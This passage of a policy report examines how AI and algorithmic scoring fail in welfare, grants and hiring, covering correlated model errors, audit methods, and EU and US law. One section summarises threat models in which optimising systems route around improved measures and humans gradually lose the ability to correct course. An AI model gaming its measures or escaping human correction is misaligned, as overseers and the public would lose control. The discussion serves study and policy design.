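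McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the Constitution and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The terminations would have been unlawful even if ChatGPT's answers had been perfectly accurate, so this was mainly misuse. Two officials, not ChatGPT, overruled the chair. But ChatGPT gave the officials written reasons for cancelling grants whose applications they had never read. Without it, they would have needed more time or help from people who might have objected.

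Some officials depart from a measure for bad reasons. Colombian officials changed poverty scores to win votes, and most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied made worse choices when they overrode the algorithm. Automation removes these officials as well as the conscientious ones, so whether a programme gains or loses depends on which kind it had.

It is also unclear how many checks agencies will give up. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT and security manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts. Rojas wants AI agents to have minimal privileges on closely monitored networks. He manages computer systems, so his remarks are weak evidence of how the department will handle benefits. Tech Policy Press, by contrast, concludes from the grants ruling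 that agencies should use language models only where accountable officials can meaningfully check the work.

### One error in many places

Suppose ten agencies each assess the same 1,000 eligible people and each wrongly refuses 5% of them. If their mistakes are independent, about 400 people receive at least one wrongful refusal, and almost nobody receives ten. If all ten use the same model and it makes the same mistakes, every agency refuses the same 50 people and none of the other 950. Both cases produce 500 wrongful refusals, but in the second, 50 people receive all of them.

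Employers that buy models from different companies may still reject the same applicants. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In a simulation with 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to interview the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview at all. If each employer had instead picked a quarter of applicants independently at random, the figure would be 0.3%. Some of the 20% were probably poor candidates whom any employer would turn down.

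Some of the similarity between models arises after their initial training, when developers teach them to follow instructions. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten models before and after this stage by giving them pairs of invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. The share of candidates whom all ten rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, partly because the models had become better at matching skills to jobs. But they had also become less likely to choose older applicants, and the share rejected by every model ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. The ten were fairly small open models, so larger commercial ones may behave differently.

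The best evidence from real applicants predates language models. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used one company, pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation every time, more than chance would produce. An applicant would have to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. In an earlier study, researchers sent 83,000 applications to large American firms, and rejections followed the pattern expected from independent decisions.

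Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry about exclusion is mistaken. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without work whether or not the employers share an algorithm. A candidate rejected by one employer can still be hired by another, because the person the first employer preferred is no longer competing. Kim and colleagues' simulations support part of this. When every employer used the same model, the people who found work got jobs they liked better. Applying for 30 jobs instead of one doubled a person's chance of work under a shared model, but multiplied it by seven when employers chose at random. A shared model therefore puts people who can't apply widely at less of a disadvantage.

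Hedden and Raghavan take another objection more seriously, that a single algorithm wastes information because several models with different errors can correct one another. Employers could get the same benefit by combining the models into one shared system, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical.

Their reply to the exclusion worry works for public jobs and scarce housing, where a place refused to one person goes to another. It works less well for a benefit that everyone eligible should receive, because wrongly refusing one person doesn't free a place for someone else. But a national benefit usually has only one decision-maker already, and Robodebt applied the same averaging error across a whole country without any AI.

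If housing, disability and food programmes that used to judge a person separately came to rely on the same or similar models, she could meet the same error in each. An appeal could also stop being an independent check if a similar model reads it. Kim and colleagues found that a model used to mark other models' answers overrated less accurate models, partly because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

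### Could institutions drift towards what is easy to measure?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested in *What failure looks like* (2019) that these problems could add up to a slow catastrophe. Trial and error works well for measurable goals, such as reducing reported crimes, but people have to rely more on judgement and argument for goals such as actual safety. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it could advance measurable goals faster than other goals. People would notice some of the damage and improve their measures, but systems optimising the new measures would find ways around those too. Eventually, human judgement might be too weak to change course.

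Christiano accepts that the early stages would be hard to recognise, because people would be getting richer and the trend would resemble familiar problems such as corporate lobbying. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* singles out the premise that the gap between easy and hard goals is much larger for machine learning than for human institutions. Its author doubts that the scenario is likely enough to worry about, but does not call the objections decisive.

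Plenty of evidence from public programmes supports the first step, that organisations neglect what they don't measure. Campbell saw it in an employment office in 1976. But this happened without AI, so it can't show that AI widens the gap. Language models might even narrow it, because they can read a whole case file instead of predicting one recorded outcome. An agency could ask a model to assess need directly rather than use a proxy such as past spending. The veterans' contracts show that a written instruction can be as bad a proxy as a number, but that case involved a weak model and a hurried prompt.

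The step in which people lose the ability to correct course has the least support. Courts ruled against the South African checks and the Arkansas algorithm, and Amsterdam ended its pilot. McMahon's ruling came 13 months after the grant cancellations. These corrections were often slow, and Australia collected unlawful debts for four years. They also relied on someone being able to reconstruct what had happened. AI could make that easier as well as harder, since Fox's prompt and ChatGPT's answers survived in a spreadsheet, whereas an official's private reasons usually leave no record.

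### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) focuses more on institutions' dependence on people than on measurement. Voting and the law give people some control over governments. Governments also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which gives officials a reason to keep them reasonably content and gives staff a chance to refuse orders. If AI does most of this work, that reason weakens, even if no AI system turns against its owners. The economy and culture could change in the same way, and changes in each area could make those in the others harder to resist.

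*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. In a democracy, people who are losing out can vote to interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that governments have less to fear from voters once they no longer depend on those voters for money or labour.

The public-sector cases support only a narrow part of this argument, that staff can restrain a programme and that software can make it easier to bypass them. The endowment's chair tried to spare some grants, and DOGE went ahead without him. None of the cases shows a government serving the public less because it no longer needs people's work.

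Welfare is evidence against the strongest version of the claim. Governments spend heavily on pensioners and severely disabled people, whose labour they don't need. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that those people have working relatives, and that today's workers pay for pensions because they expect to receive them later. If so, support for people who can't work rests partly on the bargaining power of those who can, and no country has yet tested what happens when most people lose that power.

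## How can an agency detect the problem and limit it?

Courts, journalists and outside researchers uncovered many of the failures described so far. An agency that wants to find a wrong proxy itself can't rely on the usual test of how accurately a model predicts its label.

Two towns' benefits offices could hold identical records, each showing 300 of 10,000 claims paid wrongly, to the same kinds of people. Yet all 300 claimants might have lied in one town and misread the form in the other. A model trained to predict wrong payments would be equally accurate in both, so its accuracy can't show whether it is finding fraud or confusion. To find out, the agency has to collect information that the label "paid wrongly" leaves out.

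High accuracy can even be a bad sign when an algorithm is trained on biased decisions, because the better it matches them, the more it repeats their bias. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* gives the example of St George's Medical School, which used an algorithm that learned from its past admissions decisions to screen out women and ethnic minorities.

### Testing what a score predicts

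In the same paper, the statistician Amanda Coston proposes a test that doesn't require anyone to measure the goal. It checks whether a model predicts acceptable outcomes better than one it should not be predicting:

1. Choose one or more outcomes that are reasonable stand-ins for the goal, and one that is not.
2. Using one set of past cases, recalibrate the score separately for each outcome, so that it becomes the best available estimate of that outcome's probability.
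3. In a fresh set of cases, measure how far each estimate was from what happened.
4. For each person, rank the outcomes from best predicted to worst.
5. Shuffle the ranks many times to see whether the unacceptable outcome is predicted worse than chance would explain. If it is, the model passes.

Coston tried this on American law school data. The model used applicants' entrance test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, grades at graduation and passing the bar exam, which is required to practise law. The unacceptable ones were gender and race.

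| Outcome | Model's AUC |
|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.63 |
| Grades at graduation | 0.65 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.76 |
| Gender | 0.50 |
| Race (White or not) | 0.89 |

The model passed for gender but not for race, which it predicted better than any other outcome for 91% of people. Coston also tested a version trained to hide race. Its raw scores correlated only weakly with race, so it might have passed a simple check, but it also failed once the scores were recalibrated.

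The race result needs some care because 93% of the people in the data were White. If the scores were random numbers, recalibration would give everyone a 93% chance of being White and a 50% chance of above-median grades. The average squared error would be about 0.07 for race and 0.25 for grades, so race would look better predicted even though the scores contained no information about either. A model can therefore fail partly because the unacceptable outcome is very common or very rare. The AUC doesn't have this problem, and it also suggests that the law school model is better at identifying race than success.

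Coston's second example is COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The acceptable outcome was arrest within two years, and the unacceptable ones were being under 25 and being Black. COMPAS failed on age by a wide margin. However, far fewer defendants are under 25 than are rearrested, which makes age easier to predict, as described above. COMPAS narrowly failed on race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025.

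Even if COMPAS had passed the test by predicting arrests better than it predicts race, that would have shown little, because arrests could still be a poor proxy for crime. The data also left out defendants who were in jail and had no chance to reoffend. The test can detect only problems that someone has thought of in advance.

A model may fail the test because it predicts the wrong thing or because there is too little data to tell. Coston advises collecting more data first. If the model still fails, the agency should reconsider its label and whether the task suits prediction, rather than adjust the model until it passes. An agency that tries 20 versions will probably find one that passes by luck, so the test becomes stricter as the number of versions grows.

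A benefits agency could use deliberate fraud as the acceptable outcome and innocent mistakes as the unacceptable one, but it would first have to record the two separately.

### Checking people the model did not flag

An agency that investigates only flagged claims learns how often its flags are wrong, but not what it has missed. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) measured both kinds of error in LinkedIn records that a language model had labelled. When people reread 350 of the records, they found 8 false positives and 62 cases the model had missed. The misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the bias in the study's results, though the margin of error was wide (58% to 99%). With an extra rule about location, they accounted for about half.

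The remedy is to investigate some cases at random. Take an invented office that handles 20,000 claims a year. Its model flags 1,000, and inspectors find mistakes in 300 of them. The office then checks a random 500 of the other 19,000:

| Unflagged claims | Total | Checked | Mistakes found | Estimated mistakes in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 15,200 | 400 | 16 (4%) | 608 |
| Homeowners | 3,800 | 100 | 24 (24%) | 912 |
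| All | 19,000 | 500 | 40 (8%) | 1,520 |

The office knew of 300 mistakes out of an estimated 1,820, and the model catches only 16% of the total. This is an example of the selective labels problem. Past inspectors seldom checked homeowners, so the model learned to give them low scores. With a sample of 500, the number of missed mistakes could be from about 1,060 to 1,980, but the gap between homeowners and tenants is too large to be chance.

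If the office had checked the 500 claims with the next-highest scores instead of 500 random ones, and a fifth of them had been wrong, it would have found 100 mistakes rather than 40. But if it now moves those 500 checks to homeowners, it will find about 120 a year, 20 more than the high-score checks would have, and make up the difference in three years. The random checks also bothered 460 people who had done nothing wrong, so such checks should be as light as possible.

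*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a study of American tax audits, suggests that a modest number of random checks can help a good deal. A tax agency wants both to recover unpaid tax and to estimate the total unpaid. Auditing only the most promising returns biases that estimate, but a 10% random sample cut the bias to less than 40% of its previous size. The researchers also tested a method that favours uncertain cases, as Li and colleagues' hiring model does. This method recovered about as much money as auditing the most promising returns, and audited people with higher incomes more often.

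*A note on efficient audit sample selection* (2021) describes how an agency can reuse as many of its old investigations as possible and add only the cases needed to make the sample representative of known characteristics. This saves work, but it can't correct for bias from inspectors choosing cases on hunches they never wrote down.

The people who run random audits can game them. Virginia and Wisconsin settled allegations that they had biased their food-benefit reviews to hide errors. It helps if an outside body draws the sample and inspectors don't know which cases the model flagged.

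### Other ways to find a failing proxy

People who are refused help often disappear from an agency's records. The agency can contact a random sample of them a few months later, or look for them in other records, such as hospital admissions. If refused applicants from one group end up in hospital twice as often as others with the same score, the score probably underestimates that group's need. The people who fared worst may be the hardest to trace, so a follow-up may understate the harm.

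An agency can check whether a proxy still measures what it should by tracking a second measure that nobody is rewarded for. In the 1990s, Texas judged its schools by a state test, and scores rose quickly. RAND, a research institute, found in 2000 that pupils had improved much less on a national test that had no consequences for their schools. A second measure costs money to collect, and it stops working if people gain a reason to improve their results on it, for example because ministers start praising offices that do well.

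An agency can use a pilot to compare the score with existing practice before anyone depends on it. Amsterdam's pilot was useful because the city had tested its caseworkers in the same way as the model. An agency can make a pilot look good by choosing its best office or deciding afterwards what counts as success, so it should publish its standard for success before the pilot starts.

### Choosing better measures

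Once an agency knows its label is wrong, the most direct remedy is to change it. The best evidence comes from the American hospital software, where a label combining cost and health removed most of the bias the researchers had measured. But a better label is often harder to collect or predict, and people may learn to manipulate it too. The US government, for example, pays private Medicare insurers more for patients with more recorded illnesses, and those insurers record more illnesses than traditional Medicare does for similar people.

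Using several measures helps if their errors differ. In the earlier example of need scores, averaging two measures with independent errors would raise the correlation with need from 0.71 to 0.82, and the average need of the top 5% from 1.46 to 1.68 standard deviations above the mean. A second measure adds nothing if it misses the same thing as the first. For instance, two measures based on hospital records will both miss people who never see a doctor.

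Collecting several measures also costs more than collecting one, and someone has to decide how much each one counts. Staff can then concentrate on whichever measure is easiest to improve. Requiring a minimum score on every measure prevents this, but can exclude a strong candidate who narrowly misses one minimum, as may have happened at Services Australia.

### Ranking people less finely

A score of 71 may be no better evidence of need than a score of 70. An agency can allow for this by sorting people into a few broad bands and treating everyone in a band alike. Small errors and small attempts at gaming then don't change how most people are treated. The loss of accuracy can be slight, as it was in the German jobseeker study when a four-question decision tree replaced a complex model. But near the cutoff between bands, a small change in score still matters, which creates a reason to manipulate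 it. Colombian officials gave many people scores just below a cutoff of 47, and a state with a food-benefit error rate just above a threshold has a strong reason to push its reported rate below it.

A lottery can reduce how much depends on crossing a cutoff. Suppose everyone who scores above 80 gets a place, people between 60 and 80 have a 50% chance in a draw, and people below 60 get nothing. Crossing either line raises a person's chance of a place by 50 percentage points, whereas crossing a single cutoff would raise it by 100.

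A lottery also lets an agency measure how much its help benefits people. In 2008, Oregon had about 90,000 people on a list for roughly 10,000 places in its public health insurance programme, and drew names at random. By comparing winners with losers, researchers found that insurance increased people's use of health care and reduced depression and money problems, but had no clear effect on blood pressure over the first two years. This is evidence that a public lottery can work and can help an agency learn about its programme. But because Oregon drew from the whole list, it isn't evidence that drawing among people with similar scores is better than strict ranking.

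In a lottery, some people will lose to others who need help slightly less. This will happen more often if the draw includes a wider range of scores. People can also game a lottery by entering it more than once. In 2023, over half the entries for American skilled-worker visas were for people whom several employers had entered. The government then began drawing people rather than entries, and multiple entries fell sharply.

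### Making decisions easier to correct

With an expiry date, an agency must stop using a score after, say, three years unless it can show that the score still works. The rule is meant for proxies that fail gradually. In Colombia, manipulation grew for about five years before the government replaced the formula, and a scheduled review might have caught it sooner. There is little direct evidence that expiry dates improve scoring systems. Reviews take time, and frequent changes make it harder for claimants to know whether they qualify. An agency can also turn the renewal into a formality by reporting only how well the score predicts the label it was built to predict.

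People affected by a decision often know what is wrong with their file, and rights to reasons and appeal let them supply information it lacks. Challenges by the people affected led to corrections in Arkansas's home-care programme and Australia's aged-care assessments. Appeals need trained staff, and detailed reasons can reveal how the system weights each factor, which people might exploit.

An agency can weaken appeals without abolishing them, as South Africa did by barring new evidence. Appeals favour people with the time and confidence to bring them, so a low number of appeals doesn't show that decisions are sound. Reviewing a random sample of unchallenged refusals would give better evidence.

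### Expanding the service

The more people an agency can help, the less the exact ranking matters, and an agency that helps everyone who asks doesn't need a score. In the German jobseeker study, an office with a weak model could reach most of those who would become long-term unemployed if it saw more people.

This is usually the most expensive remedy, and it can leave fewer resources for the people in greatest need. An agency with a target for places could also manipulate the number by halving the length of each course and reporting twice as many places. The remedy makes sense only for help that people want, since expanding something like fraud investigations would mean investigating more innocent people.

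### European law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Public agencies will mostly need the last of these exceptions. The rule applies to simple formulas as well as AI, so it would cover a European version of Robodebt.

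The EU's highest court, the CJEU, held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer or end a contract. This limits the argument, made by many agencies, that the rule doesn't apply to them because a person makes the final decision. In the case, a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA would not tell her how it weighted the factors in her score, and said that its customers made the decisions. But banks refused a loan almost every time an applicant had a poor score.

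The court wanted to close a gap in people's rights. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The judgment's implications are less clear for an agency that calculates a score and makes the decision itself. Officials who follow a score in nearly every case are in much the same position as the banks. But the Austrian court that cleared the employment service's model in 2025 relied on advisers' authority to override it, and the evidence on overrides suggests that people may have that authority without using it.

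Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that a European Commission proposal would stop treating automated decisions as prohibited except in limited cases. A draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its final negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In mid-November, the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the changes as "planned" (in German) on its *Digitaler Omnibus* page, so the existing article still applies.

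### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists recruitment software and some AI used to give access to essential public services as "high-risk". The Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Developers of such systems must manage risks, document the design, test its accuracy and make human oversight possible. Public bodies that use them must assess the effects on people's rights. The Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, so a points formula or an income-averaging program could do the same harm without being subject to these duties.

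Most of the duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and recruitment. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An agency that launches a system in November 2027 could therefore have more than two and a half years to comply, but would have to comply from the first day if it launched a month later.

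The amendment also makes it easier to look for bias. Organisations that use AI, as well as those that develop it, may now process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose, if it is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards. Coston's test for race requires such data.

### American hiring rules

New York City has required an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools since 2023. An independent auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, and the employer must publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit doesn't test whether the tool selects good workers, so a tool that chose people at random would do very well. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers largely decide whether theirs does. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a study published in 2024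 and found only 18 published audits.

State rules also concentrate on discrimination. Since October 2025, California's regulations have made clear that its existing discrimination law covers automated hiring systems, and that whether an employer tested for bias can count as evidence. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that result in discrimination and from using postcodes as a stand-in for a protected group. It also requires them to tell people when they use AI in hiring. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that also covers decisions about public services, but postponed its start the following year.

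### Does any rule require proof that the proxy fits the goal?

None of these European, state or city rules generally requires an agency to prove that its label matches the purpose of its programme. The AI Act comes fairly close. Its rules on data, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 10*, require developers to set out their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". A developer who has to write "we assume that spending measures need" may notice the problem, and so may a regulator, although testing the assumption is harder than writing it down.

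The SCHUFA judgment refers to a German law with a stricter test, which requires the data behind a score to be "demonstrably relevant" to the behaviour it predicts. The law covers decisions about contracts, such as loans, and the German court that referred the case doubted that the provision was compatible with EU law. The test also doesn't address whether the score predicts the right behaviour. Past spending is demonstrably relevant to future spending, so the American hospital software could have met that standard. The CJEU said that national laws authorising automated decisions must require "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures", which also leaves open what a system should predict.

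The closest rule is much older than any of these. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than White ones, and the company had not shown that they were related to job performance. Under federal law today, if a hiring method disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, the employer must show that the method is "job related" and a business necessity.

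An employer can't meet that standard just by showing that a test accurately predicts whom its recruiters used to hire. But an applicant generally has to show the disparity first. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, although applicants can still sue. The rule covers jobs, not benefits or care, and it offers no remedy against a test that rejects good candidates from every group at the same rate.
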